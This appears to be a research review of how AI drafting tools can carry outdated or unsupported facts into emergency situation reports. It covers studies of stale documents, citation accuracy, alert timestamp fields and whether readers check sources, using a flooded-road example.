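An older fact has had more time to be copied into other documents. By 4:50 p.m., the drafting tool may have four documents listing Route 9 as closed and one describing the bridge as passable. All four come from a single post, so they are no better evidence than the post alone.

Models don't reliably discount such repetition. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models up to ten documents that contradicted their initial answers to disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Depending on the model, distinct documents changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, while paraphrases of a single document changed it in 70% to 77%.

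Repetition worked only when there were enough copies. In the largest model, one or two distinct documents were more persuasive than one or two paraphrases. Repetition also had less influence when the model had already seen a document from each side, which is closer to the Route 9 case. The documents had no publication dates, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a clear "4:05 p.m." on the newer message would have outweighed the copies.

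A model can also favor the older version because of what it learned in training. It may have learned that the high school is the county's usual shelter or that a former sheriff is still in office, but it can't have learned that Route 9 flooded this afternoon. Naphade found that larger models generally changed their answers less when given documents, though size explained less than half of the variation between models.

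The British fact-checking charity Full Fact saw possible examples of this problem in a trial that began in February 2026. Its reporters asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing corrections, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Grok corrected one error about Zohran Mamdani but then gave the wrong answer that he was not mayor of New York, perhaps because its training data predated his term. Three Gemini models and ChatGPT mistook a video of a September 2025 march for a May 2026 march of the same name. One of the Gemini models repeated the mistake after Full Fact published its correction.

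Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and OpenAI also argued that such access differs from ordinary use of ChatGPT. These objections are fair if the question is what the public sees, but an agency's drafting tool may well use the same kind of channel and keep an older model for months.

### Facts carried forward from the last report

Staff rarely write a situation report from scratch. They may give the model the previous report and the new messages and ask for an update. If no new message mentions Route 9, the closure stays in the report, which now has a later time on its cover. After two or three updates, a reader can't tell whether somebody has checked the bridge again or the model has only copied the line from the previous report.

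The model may also repeat the old status even when it has received the update. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models complete logs of 2,048 operations, such as moving parcels between storage slots, and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and nine of its failures were responses that hit the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given only the current state, so their difficulty was in working out that state from the log.

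Those logs are far more complex than a normal situation report because each operation depends on earlier ones. In 24 simpler purchasing and scheduling scenarios with changing constraints, four reasoning models each chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 attempts. A strong model would probably handle a single change, such as a reopened bridge. The risk is greater in a long incident with hundreds of linked changes, such as patients moving between hospitals or residents between shelters.

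Models may make more mistakes when a change takes effect only after a later line confirms it. In 17 exploratory scenarios with such delays, Opus 4.8 got 12 right, compared with 16 when the log stated each effect where it happened. An emergency log contains many pending changes, such as "Route 9 to reopen after inspection", with the inspection result 40 entries later.

Guo and colleagues also looked inside smaller open models to see what goes wrong. In one set of tests, 331 of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 wrong answers were earlier values of the item it was asked about. The current value was usually still detectable in the model's internal state. The problem was in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next word. If one current value and five old ones receive equal attention scores, the old ones together get five sixths of the total.

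Mentioning the old value again can make this worse, even when the text marks it as history. When the researchers moved such a mention closer to the question, Qwen's rate of old answers rose from 15% to 37%. GPT-4o gave no old answers in either arrangement. For weaker models, the helpful line "Route 9, closed earlier today, has reopened" carries a small risk because it repeats "closed".

Other models besides Qwen show this pattern. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that earlier information interfered with recall of later information more than the reverse in all 39 models it tested. More than 97% of the wrong answers contained no sign of uncertainty. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that as updates accumulate, the errors shift from recently replaced values to much older ones, and eventually to values that never appeared in the input. If staff have revised a shelter count dozens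 of times, a summary could therefore contain either an outdated number or a hallucinated one.

### How likely is a fact to be stale?

A simple formula gives a rough answer:

P(stale) = 1 − exp(−age / mean time between changes)

Age is the time since a fact's as-of time. If changes happen at random, at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one change in that time is 1 − exp(−age / mean time between changes). To derive this, we can divide the age into many short intervals, each with a small chance of containing a change. The chance that none of them contains a change is the product of many numbers slightly below one, and it approaches exp(−age / mean time between changes) as the intervals shrink.

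If a status changes every 3 hours on average, someone who reads it 90 minutes after its as-of time has a 1 − exp(−0.5) = 0.39 chance of reading an outdated status.

| Mean time between changes | 30 minutes old | 90 minutes old | 6 hours old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.998 |
| 3 hours | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| 12 hours | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.39 |

If a summary contains ten independent facts like the 3-hour one, all 90 minutes old, the chance that all ten are still true is exp(−5), or 0.007. On average, about four are stale. A single such fact has less than a 10% chance of being stale only if somebody confirmed it within the last 19 minutes. To keep the chance that any of the ten is stale below 10%, somebody must have confirmed them all within the last two minutes.

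Using the wrong time in the formula can give a very different result. If road closures change every 3 hours on average, the Route 9 line has a 0.65 chance of being stale when the supervisor reads it, three hours and ten minutes after its as-of time. Using the time on the summary instead would give 0.05.

Real incidents violate the assumptions. Changes cluster when a storm peaks or the wind turns, so an average over the whole incident understates how quickly facts go out of date at those times. Some changes follow a schedule. An overnight shelter count, for example, is fairly safe to use until the next count, when it immediately becomes out of date.

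Facts also change together. The same rain may close three roads, and a fall in the river level may reopen them all. If all ten facts always changed at the same moment, the chance of at least one stale fact would be 0.39 instead of over 0.99. Most summaries probably fall between these two figures.

A status can also change back. If a road closes, reopens and closes again, an old report that it is closed becomes correct again. For a road that switches between open and closed at the same average rate in both directions, the chance that a 90-minute-old status is wrong is 0.32, not the 0.39 given by the original formula, and it never exceeds one half. A death toll hardly ever returns to an earlier figure, so the original formula suits it better in this respect.

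The mean time between changes is the hardest number to get, and the 3 hours used here is only an illustration. An agency could estimate its own figure from past logs, separately for roads, shelters and evacuation zones, if the logs record when each status ended. It could then set its search software to match. Grofsky's recency score decays in the same way as the chance that a fact is still true. A 14-day half-life suits facts that change about every 20 days, while facts that change every 3 hours need a half-life of about two hours.

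## How often are AI-drafted incident reports wrong or unsupported?

The formula gives the chance that a fact has changed, but not the share of lines in real drafts that are wrong. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) has the closest measurement for situation reports. It compared 261 reports by language models with 121 by humanitarian organizations such as the UN's relief coordination office, the Red Cross federation and UNICEF. The reports covered Cyclone Idai (southern Africa, 2019), Hurricanes Irma and Maria (2017), the Puebla earthquake (Mexico, 2017) and the Kerala floods (India, 2018).

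Kumar used two DeepSeek models to write reports from English-language Twitter posts alone. For each day with at least 30 posts in a research collection, a model wrote one report from up to 400 of that day's posts. Kumar gave each model two kinds of prompt, a general one and one that listed the topics to cover.

### Drafts that look complete

To decide what a report should contain, Kumar started with 56 professional reports on Cyclone Idai. A model labeled the kinds of information in each report, software grouped similar labels, and Kumar turned the 25 most widespread groups into 15 topics. These topics include casualties, displaced people, food, funding, access problems, and the report's own date and issuer.

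Other models then judged each report topic by topic, giving it one point if the information was present, half a point if it was partly present and nothing if it was absent. The report's score is the average across topics. For example, a report with nine topics present, four partly present and two absent would score (9 + 4 × 0.5) / 15 = 0.73.

On Cyclone Idai, the best group of machine drafts scored 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821, a difference well within chance. The other three judges scored the professional reports above every group of drafts. Judges read only the first 20,000 characters of each report, which cut off more than half of the professional reports on Idai, Irma and Maria. When Kumar had 12 of these longer reports judged in full, their scores rose by 0.056 on average, about nine times the drafts' lead. The drafts covered the topics about as fully as the professional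 reports, but there's no good evidence that they covered them better.

These scores measure only whether information is present. A draft that puts the death toll at 20 when it is 200 can still get full marks for casualties.

### Where the numbers came from

Kumar therefore tested the figures separately. Software extracted the numbers from each draft and looked for them in that day's posts and professional reports.

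| Share of figures | Idai | Irma | Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures that appear in the draft | 11.0% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Official casualty figures that appear in the draft | 33.0% | 52.1% | 12.5% |
| Draft figures that appear in the official report | 14.9% | 16.3% | 15.3% |
| Draft figures that appear in the day's posts | 85.4% | 90.1% | 85.8% |
| Official figures that appear in the day's posts | 14.3% | 14.3% | 19.6% |

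The drafts missed most of the official figures because few of those figures were in the Twitter posts. The models mostly repeated numbers from the posts, and a stronger model could not have found an official shelter count that nobody had posted.

Even the last row of the table is probably too high. The software counted any identical number as a match, so 12 trucks in a report could match 12 injured people in a post. Kumar checked 25 of the matches between official reports and posts by hand, and only four referred to the same thing. Of 50 official figures that the software had not found in the posts, five were there in another form. Applying both error rates to the totals suggests that the posts contained about 11% of the official figures, though the small samples leave a wide margin of error. The matches between drafts and posts were much more reliable, with 24 of 25 correct.

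The two smaller sets of reports fit the same explanation. For Puebla and Kerala, 36% and 39% of official figures matched a number in the posts, and the drafts reproduced more of them, 21% and 22%. Each result comes from only eight pairs of reports.

In this table, about 85% of the draft figures were missing from the same-day official report, which makes them unverified but not necessarily false. A resident may post that 20 houses on a street have flooded before any official has counted them. Only 10% to 15% of the figures had no match in the posts. Some of those may be hallucinated, and others may be totals that the model calculated, so neither percentage is a hallucination rate. The comparison with the posts also slightly favors the models, because the software searched all of the day's posts, including any that the model had not received.

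A figure that matches a post can still be wrong, because the person who posted it may have been mistaken or may have repeated a morning death toll in the evening. Kumar did not count outdated figures separately, so the study gives no rate for them.

### Missing dates and issuers

The drafts were consistently weak on one of the 15 topics, identifying information such as the report's date, issuing body and update number. Kumar compared scores on this topic in 12 combinations of disaster and judge, and professional reports beat even the best-scoring group of drafts in each, by 0.20 to 0.46 points out of 1. One judge, a Qwen model, gave no usable verdict on this topic for half of the professional reports on Idai, but the result is the same in the other 11 combinations.

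No other gap was as consistent. For example, according to one judge, the drafts covered displaced people much less often than the professional reports did for Idai, slightly less often for Maria and slightly more often for Irma. Studying Idai alone would have made displacement look like a general weakness of machine drafts.

An emergency office could fix part of the problem with a template, since staff know the office's name and the report number. The age of each figure is harder to supply. The 56 professional reports on Idai contain 395 as-of dates, about seven per report, and 413 phrases that attribute information to a source. If someone posts "200 people at the school" without saying when they were counted, a model would have to invent the time.

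### How far the results apply

Kumar alone approved the list of topics and scored the 100 items used to check the judges. Kumar scored the items without seeing the judges' verdicts. The best judge agreed with Kumar on 91 of the 100, and the other three agreed 79% to 86% of the time. A second annotator with experience writing situation reports might have disagreed more.

The posts came from a labeled sample of about 77,000 tweets, out of roughly 24 million. An operations center has dispatch logs, road listings and calls from shelter managers, so a model used there would probably reproduce far more than 11% of the official figures. It might also make errors that didn't appear in Kumar's test, such as carrying over a closure from the previous report.

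Nobody used the drafts in an emergency. Kumar did not measure whether they could be useful by arriving before the official report, though that speed is a large part of the case for using social media. Kumar recommends treating such a draft as an unverified signal and getting the figures from official channels instead.

### How good are reports written by people?

Professional reports have gaps too. Their average scores on the three main disasters ranged from 0.71 to 0.85.

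| Disaster | Professional reports | Average, Gemini judge | Average, GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclone Idai | 56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Hurricane Irma | 19 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Hurricane Maria | 25 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The Idai reports have an advantage because Kumar drew the topics from them, so the averages for Irma and Maria are a fairer guide to what a professional report usually contains. Some omissions are also deliberate, since a one-page snapshot isn't meant to cover education and funding. For the Puebla earthquake, where most of the professional products were snapshots or infographics, the average was 0.50 or 0.57, depending on the judge. An agency testing a drafting tool should compare the tool's drafts with its own past reports of the same length, because if it expects a score of 1, it will reject drafts that are as complete as its staff's.

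This baseline measures completeness, not how often people get facts wrong in situation reports. *Assessing On-the-Ground Disaster Impact Using Online Data Sources* (2025) gives some indirect evidence on errors by comparing news stories and social media posts about US disasters with SHELDUS, a database of losses from natural hazards. After Hurricane Irma, the media reported deaths and injuries in Orange County, Florida, that do not appear in the database. SHELDUS may have omitted them, or reporters may have included deaths that the storm caused only indirectly, while SHELDUS counts direct losses. Annotators who assessed property damage, injuries and deaths in 12 counties agreed with one another only moderately, and disagreed most about property damage.

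People also mix up events, as West Midlands Police did with the 5,000 officers, but a few cases and a disputed database entry aren't enough to establish an error rate. The lack of a rate matters to anyone deciding how much checking a draft needs. For example, a tool that gets 3% of lines wrong would make reports worse if staff used to get 1% wrong, and better if they used to get 6% wrong.

### Chatbots and the news

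Much larger studies have tested chatbots on current events, which is close to how someone in an emergency office might ask one for the latest on a fire. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one with the BBC in late May and early June 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%.

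Gemini raised the overall figure considerably because 76% of its answers had a significant problem, mostly with sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three products. All four had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

The EBU describes outdated information as one of the most common problems but gives no separate rate for it. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told a journalist that Francis was the pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Copilot also said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006.

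The study's closest equivalent to an incident report was the question "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Even excluding sourcing problems, 47% of the answers had a significant fault, the second-worst result among the 30 standard questions. The earthquake had happened two months earlier, so the toll was no longer changing quickly. But the early counts were still online, and the Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that the assistants often combined articles from different times.

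These products have since improved. In the BBC's own part of the research, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025.

A more recent study, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), found a much lower error rate. It put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. The questions came from same-day BBC stories in six languages. The chatbots answered 88.1% correctly overall, with scores ranging from 69% for GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, to nearly 96% for Gemini 3 Flash.

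Answering multiple-choice questions is easier than writing a summary. On one day in April, the researchers also asked the questions without showing the options, and accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. Accuracy fell further when they changed a detail in the question so that it assumed something false: models that had scored 88% to 96% dropped to between 19% and 70%. If a supervisor asks "Why is Route 14 closed?" when it is open, the model may well invent a reason.

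Suzgun and colleagues sorted all 1,497 errors by cause, and only 27 of them, or 1.8%, involved outdated or mistimed information. This low share is weak evidence that models rarely report stale facts, because the questions gave them few chances to do so. Most questions asked for a fixed detail in one article, such as a quotation or the place where a crash happened, and every question stated the day's date. Other categories may also contain some outdated answers. Nearly 33% of the errors came from a source on the right subject with different details, and an answer that used the previous day's count could easily have been put in that category.

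### Questions about facts that change

In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on questions whose answers change. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 70.1% correctly with web search and 48.6% without it. Claude Opus 4.6 got 49.3% with search.

The researchers then looked for the cause of each failure by the two best models. They first checked whether the search had found the necessary evidence, then gave the model only the right pages and asked again. If it now answered correctly, they put the other pages back. If it then failed again, they concluded that those pages had caused the error. Such pages were the main cause of failure. The models had often found everything they needed but relied on a conflicting page.

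Suzgun and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that over 70% of errors came from finding the wrong source or none at all. The results probably differ because the questions did. A detail in this morning's BBC story rarely has an older version online, whereas Hu and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that do. Incident information has both problems. Suzgun and colleagues found that searches failed most often on very local details, such as an incident in one village. A county's road closures are just as local, and they also have many older versions.

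Hu and colleagues also argue that earlier tests were too easy. In the Wikipedia-based test by Ouyang and colleagues, nearly every misleading document was older than the correct one, so a model could succeed by always choosing the newest document. On the real web, the newest page may be an unreliable copy of an old claim, or it may cover a different area, such as a statewide closure list issued after the county's list.

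*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) isolates the effect of a single outdated document, using questions on subjects such as medicine, law and software where accepted knowledge has changed. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from memory. Given one outdated document, it abandoned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had previously got right. The effect was weaker on software questions, and larger models were not consistently safer than smaller ones.

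That 89% is the chance of an error once the model has received an old document. The share of lines in a draft that are stale for this reason is 89% of the share that depend on an old document. If 5% of the lines in a summary depended on one, about 4.5% of the lines would be stale. In an incident, the chance of an error from an old document might be even higher than 89%, because a model with no training data about Route 9 has no correct answer in memory to contradict the old notice.

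### Why the rates can't be compared

| Study | What it counted | Rate | Outdated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Official figures missing from drafts | 89–95% | Not counted separately |
| EBU | Answers with a significant problem | 45% | Common, but no rate |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Wrong multiple-choice answers | 12% | 1.8% of errors |
| Hu and colleagues | Wrong answers by the best model | 30% | Mixed with other misleading pages |
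| *Stale-Document Poisoning* | Correct medical answers lost after one old document | 89% | All of them |

The rates range from 12% to 95% mainly because the studies counted different things. An answer with six correct statements and one bad source counts as a failure in the EBU's 45%. A rate per statement would be much lower for the same text. If 2% of a tool's statements are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a report of 20 statements contains at least one error is 1 − 0.98^20 = 0.33. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a 2% error rate for a tool that makes errors in about a third of its 20-statement reports.

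The choice of questions also has a large effect on the measured error rate. Hu and colleagues took some of their questions from a collection whose writers revised each question until leading models failed it. A 30% error rate on such questions is weak evidence of the error rate on ordinary ones.

Tests also use different standards of truth. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often they hallucinate, has them summarize articles from a private collection. This kind of test can show whether a summary adds anything to its source, but not whether the source is out of date. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) reports that 86.3% of its system's answers were relevant, but a relevant answer can still be false. The study scored citations separately because a cited source may not support the claim.

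Some popular scores can favor less complete drafts. In Kumar's study, BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, tended to be lower for more complete drafts, partly because they were longer. Yet a 2026 contest for systems that write situation reports from crisis posts used BERTScore for half of its ranking. When a model was asked to rate each draft's usefulness and credibility from 1 to 10, its ratings rose slightly with completeness for Idai but fell for Irma and Maria.

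The reference answers in a test can go out of date. When Hu and colleagues checked apparent failures by hand, they found some errors in the reference answers, and 76% of those errors occurred because the correct answer had changed after the reference was written. If facts change every few hours, a fixed set of reference answers would be outdated within the day.

None of these studies followed an operations center through an incident, so none measured how often stale facts appear in a center's drafts. To measure this, a researcher would need to know, for example, when Route 9 reopened, what the draft said about the road, and when the supervisor read that line. A finished situation report saved without the road department's log shows only what the draft said.

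## Do source citations and timestamps let a reader spot a bad fact?

A citation can help a reader catch an invented fact, but an outdated fact will still match its source. To catch an outdated fact, the reader also needs to know how old it is and who could confirm it.

### How precise is the citation?

A citation can cover a whole report, a paragraph or a single claim. If a report lists six sources at the end, a reader checking the Route 9 line may have to read all six. Citing sources after each paragraph narrows the search, but a paragraph about a road, a shelter and a river forecast probably needs three sources, and the reader still has to work out which source supports which claim. A citation on each claim removes that work.

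Some systems also store the supporting text. *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models* (Zhang and Oussalah, 2026) describes one that searches humanitarian reports for statements about what cash aid achieved. It keeps each statement with its supporting passage, so a reader can compare the two without opening the report. On 100 expert-labeled reports, working from these passages also raised three models' overall scores by about 1 to 4 points out of 100.

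Naming a source helps the reader much less than linking to it. "The road department reports that Route 9 is closed" names a source but gives the reader nothing to open. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 chatbot answers from saved conversations. Of these, 31.9% appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The saved records may have lost some links, so the true gap could be smaller.

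### Testing the citations

Citations can be checked for precision, which is the share of cited sources that support the statement they are attached to, and for recall, which is the share of statements that have enough support from their citations.

| Statement in the draft | Citations | Citations that support it | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 9 is closed at Mill Creek bridge. | 2 | 2 | Yes |
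| The high school shelter has 40 free beds. | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| The river will crest at 9 p.m. | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Route 14 is closed. | 1 | 0 | No |
| Crews evacuated 12 residents by boat. | 0 | 0 | No |

Four of the six citations support their statements, so precision is 67%. Three of the five statements have full support, so recall is 60%. A buyer should ask for both figures, because a tool could reach 100% precision by citing sources only for its easiest statements.

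If the supervisor reads this draft at 5 p.m., the first line is an hour out of date but still counts as a success on both precision and recall. A draft could score 100% on both measures with every line out of date.

### Citations in automated humanitarian reports

Ivan Decostanzi, Yelena Mejova and Kyriaki Kalimeri measured both in *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (December 2025). They chose six natural disasters and seven conflicts or outbreaks of violence, and limited each to one week in one place. For each event they had 47 to 143 documents from relief agencies and news outlets, 1,117 in total.

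Their software split the documents into four-sentence passages and grouped them by subject. GPT-4o wrote questions about each group, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the questions from retrieved passages, with citations. A final step compared each claim with the retrieved documents and corrected citations that seemed to point to the wrong document.

Annotators then checked ten answers per event, which contained 983 claims and 1,146 citations.

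| Measure | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 76.3% | 5.9% | 17.8% |
| Citation recall | 76.4% | 5.9% | 17.7% |

At this rate, a draft with 20 claims would have about five without full support. (The paper's text gives a combined figure of about 86% for full and partial support, but the figures in its table add up to 82%.) The researchers also sorted the faulty citations by cause. Of all citations, 5.1% were incorrect, 4.5% relied on an inference that the source didn't state, 4.3% were unnecessary, and 3.0% involved hallucinated content.

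The annotators mostly agreed with one another, scoring 0.90 for precision and 0.81 for recall, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper also compares human ratings with a language model's and reports an F1 score of 0.81. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. This score is for judging whether answers were relevant, so it does not show whether a model can check citations. It is also less impressive than it sounds, because people judged 86.3% of the answers relevant. If the model rated the same answers, it could have scored 0.93 by calling every one relevant.

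Five humanitarian experts compared the finished reports with reports from two other systems, and none of the three systems did particularly well on reliability. Decostanzi and colleagues note that even one wrong citation can undermine trust in a whole report.

The annotators judged whether documents supported a claim, not whether the claim was still true. If a week of documents contained shelter counts from Monday and Saturday, an answer that gave Monday's outdated count with the right citation would get full marks.

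The citation-correcting step could even reinforce an outdated fact. Four fifths of its matching score comes from keyword overlap, which is the number of words a claim and a document share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. The claim "Route 9 is closed at Mill Creek bridge" has an overlap of 7/11, or 0.64, with the post "Route 9 closed at Mill Creek bridge, water over deck", but only 3/11, or 0.27, with the later message "Mill Creek bridge passable, one lane". The software would therefore cite the old post, which is the correct citation for the claim but makes the outdated information look well sourced.

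Besides its citation, each fast-changing fact needs an as-of time, a source of record to ask for an update, and an expiry time after which nobody should rely on the fact without asking that source.

### Time fields in emergency alerts

Emergency alerts already have a format with most of these fields. The Common Alerting Protocol, or CAP, lets an agency write one alert and send it to phones, sirens, broadcasters and road signs. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010) defines the fields.

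| Field | What it contains | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| sender | Who issued the message | Yes |
| sent | When they issued it | Yes |
| effective | When the information takes effect (same as "sent" if missing) | No |
| expires | When the information stops being in effect | No |
| msgType | Whether the message is new, an Update, a Cancel or a system reply | Yes |
| references | Which earlier messages this one refers to | No |

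An Update replaces the earlier messages listed under "references", and a Cancel withdraws them. Each reference includes the earlier message's sender, identifier and sending time. These fields would have made it easy to put the city of Kerrville's two notices of July 8, 2025 in order, since both had the same title and date and neither gave an hour.

CAP also has a status field that can mark a message as an exercise. A label like that could have prevented the false fire alert from the training exercise in Frederick, Colorado, but voice radio has no such field.

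The expiry time is a weak point because it is optional. If the sender leaves it out, OASIS lets each recipient decide when the message expires, so one app might show the alert for an hour and another for a day. Google's *Event changes or expiration*, a guide for agencies that publish alerts, recommends setting an expiry time as the best way to end an alert. It also requires every Update or Cancel to reference at least one earlier message.

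According to the same guide, agencies should remove old alerts from their feeds after a period such as 24 to 48 hours. Until then, a feed can still contain expired and canceled alerts. A drafting tool that copies everything in the feed could include an evacuation order that ended yesterday, so it needs to check each alert's expiry time against the current time and follow the references between alerts to find cancellations.

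Letting an alert expire works well for a thunderstorm warning, because the storm moves on. But a flooded road may still be closed when its notice expires, so expiry should mean only that somebody needs to check again whether the road is open.

CAP has no standard field for when somebody observed a fact. An alert about Route 9 would show that the department sent it at 2:10 p.m., but not that the crew saw the water at 1:50. An agency could put the earlier time in a custom field, though other agencies' software might ignore it.

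### Times on a standard incident form

American responders summarize major incidents on a form called the ICS 209, usually once a day or once per shift. The instructions, *ICS 209 Incident Status Summary*, call the form a "snapshot in time" and warn that readers may have newer information. They also ask agencies to decide which sources will be authoritative once the form is out of date.

The form records whether the report is the first, an update or the last, what period it covers, and when it was prepared and submitted. It counts casualties and other affected people both for the current reporting period and for the incident to date. A model summarizing the form has to keep these counts separate. If 12 people were injured during the latest period and 40 since the incident began, "12 people have been injured" is wrong even if the citation to the form is correct.

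Under the same instructions, only the authority in charge of an evacuation or shelter should report its numbers, to avoid conflicting counts. Staff may estimate the number of people in shelters if they mark it as an estimate, but they must not estimate deaths.

All of these times apply to the whole form. It has a box for the number of people in temporary shelters but none for the time of the count, so an overnight count looks as recent as the form. A model can make this worse by leaving out the form's date. In Kumar's study, machine-written reports omitted it more often than professional ones did.

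### One shelter record

Suppose that the Red Cross shelter desk sends this record during the Mill Creek flood.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Shelter | Mill Creek High School |
| Free beds | 40 |
| As-of time | 3:15 p.m. |
| Source of record | Red Cross shelter desk |
| Sent | 3:25 p.m. |
| Expires | 4:15 p.m. |
| Replaces | Record sent at 2:25 p.m. |

At 3:40 p.m. a draft could correctly use the sentence "Mill Creek High School had 40 free beds at 3:15 p.m., according to the Red Cross shelter desk."

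By 5 p.m. the record has been out of date for 45 minutes. The sentence is still true of 3:15, but a dispatcher might read it and send a bus with 40 people. The summary should now read "Mill Creek High School: free beds unconfirmed since 3:15 p.m. Call the Red Cross shelter desk before sending anyone." If the desk replies at 5:10 that the shelter is full, a new record should replace the old one, and the line should become "Mill Creek High School was full at 5:10 p.m."

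Having software delete expired lines could be dangerous. If a road closure disappears from a summary, a reader may reasonably conclude that the road has reopened, and if an evacuation order disappears, residents may think they can go home. Keeping the line and marking it as unconfirmed avoids both problems but makes the report longer.

A bed count needs a much shorter expiry time than the school's address. An agency can set that time by choosing the highest chance of a stale fact it will accept and solving the earlier formula for time. For a status that changes every 3 hours on average, a 10% limit gives the same 19 minutes as before, and a 28% limit gives about an hour. With ten shelters, staff would have to make ten calls an hour to renew every record hourly, and more than 30 to renew each one every 19 minutes. An office with one employee couldn't keep that up, so it might reserve the short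 expiry times for shelters that are nearly full.

A fact can also change before its expiry time. If the shelter fills at 3:30 p.m., its record still looks valid for another 45 minutes unless the desk sends an update.

### Filling in facts from a feed

An agency can avoid some errors by having the model write only the general description, while ordinary software copies the facts that change from the official feed into fixed places in the report. These include the shelter's name, bed count, as-of time and source. The model then can't turn 40 beds into 400 or name the wrong school as the shelter. The software can also refresh these values whenever someone opens the report, whereas a generated sentence stays the same until someone regenerates or edits it.

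Staff still have to check the text around the copied fields. For example, a model could write "shelters have plenty of room" at 3:40 p.m. above a table showing that every shelter is full.

The method also depends entirely on the feed being accurate. If the shelter fills at 3:30 and nobody updates the record until 5:10, the software copies the wrong number, and the citation to an official source makes it more convincing. Checking the report against the feed won't reveal the error, because they match. Only someone who is at the shelter or calls it can find out.

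A lagging feed can also look current. Suppose it refreshes every five minutes, but shelter managers enter their counts only at midnight. At 5 p.m. the feed shows "last updated 4:55 p.m." beside a count that is 17 hours old. The time shown with a count has to come from the individual record, and the summary should mark the count as unconfirmed once that record expires. This also helps if the connection fails, when the last number could otherwise stay on the screen all night without a warning.

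### Do readers open citations?

Source citations and timestamps mostly don't let a reader spot a bad fact. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in its answers. Participants saw no citations, one citation or five. They checked the citations on only 9.8% of the 1,976 answers that had them, even though hovering over a citation's number to see its web address counted as checking. More than half of the participants who saw citations never checked one.

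People may not check sources even when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. Hover and click rates were below 25% for every system and highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5. This was a small preliminary study of 2025 products, but *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which participants opened at least one source 22% to 28% of the time.

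Citations raise trust even when nobody opens them. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers more when they had citations, even if the citations were random links from other people's questions. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. In a preregistered experiment with 4,927 American adults, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) also found that reference links increased people's trust in AI search answers and their willingness to share them. When the nine topics were taken separately, the effect was significant for only three, including policies to fight inflation.

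Ding and colleagues found that random citations produced less trust than valid ones, but Li and Aral found no difference in trust between valid links and invalid or hallucinated ones. The results may differ because random links are often visibly off topic, while hallucinated ones can look right.

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. We can't tell whether checking lowered their trust or doubt led them to check. If doubt comes first, as the researchers' theory predicts, readers are least likely to check the errors that look most plausible.

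None of these experiments tested whether people notice a time next to a fact. But most readers won't open a link, so the as-of time should be in the sentence itself.

Marking facts as unconfirmed may discourage readers from checking them. When Li and Aral colored the parts of an answer where the model had low confidence, trust fell, but people also clicked on fewer links. Biswas and Lin found weak evidence in the other direction, since users were slightly more likely to ask for support than to dispute an answer when it expressed uncertainty. But many of those users were asking the same chatbot that had made the claim, which isn't an independent check. An "unconfirmed" line should therefore give the phone number of the source of record.

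### When readers do look

Opening the source doesn't guarantee that a reader will spot a bad fact either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They then saw an AI system's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

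Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. No group saw the AI's answers without citations, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the citations.

The physicians' opinion of the sources was closely linked to what they did next.

| Situation | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source seemed to support the AI |
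|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong: physician adopted the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| AI wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

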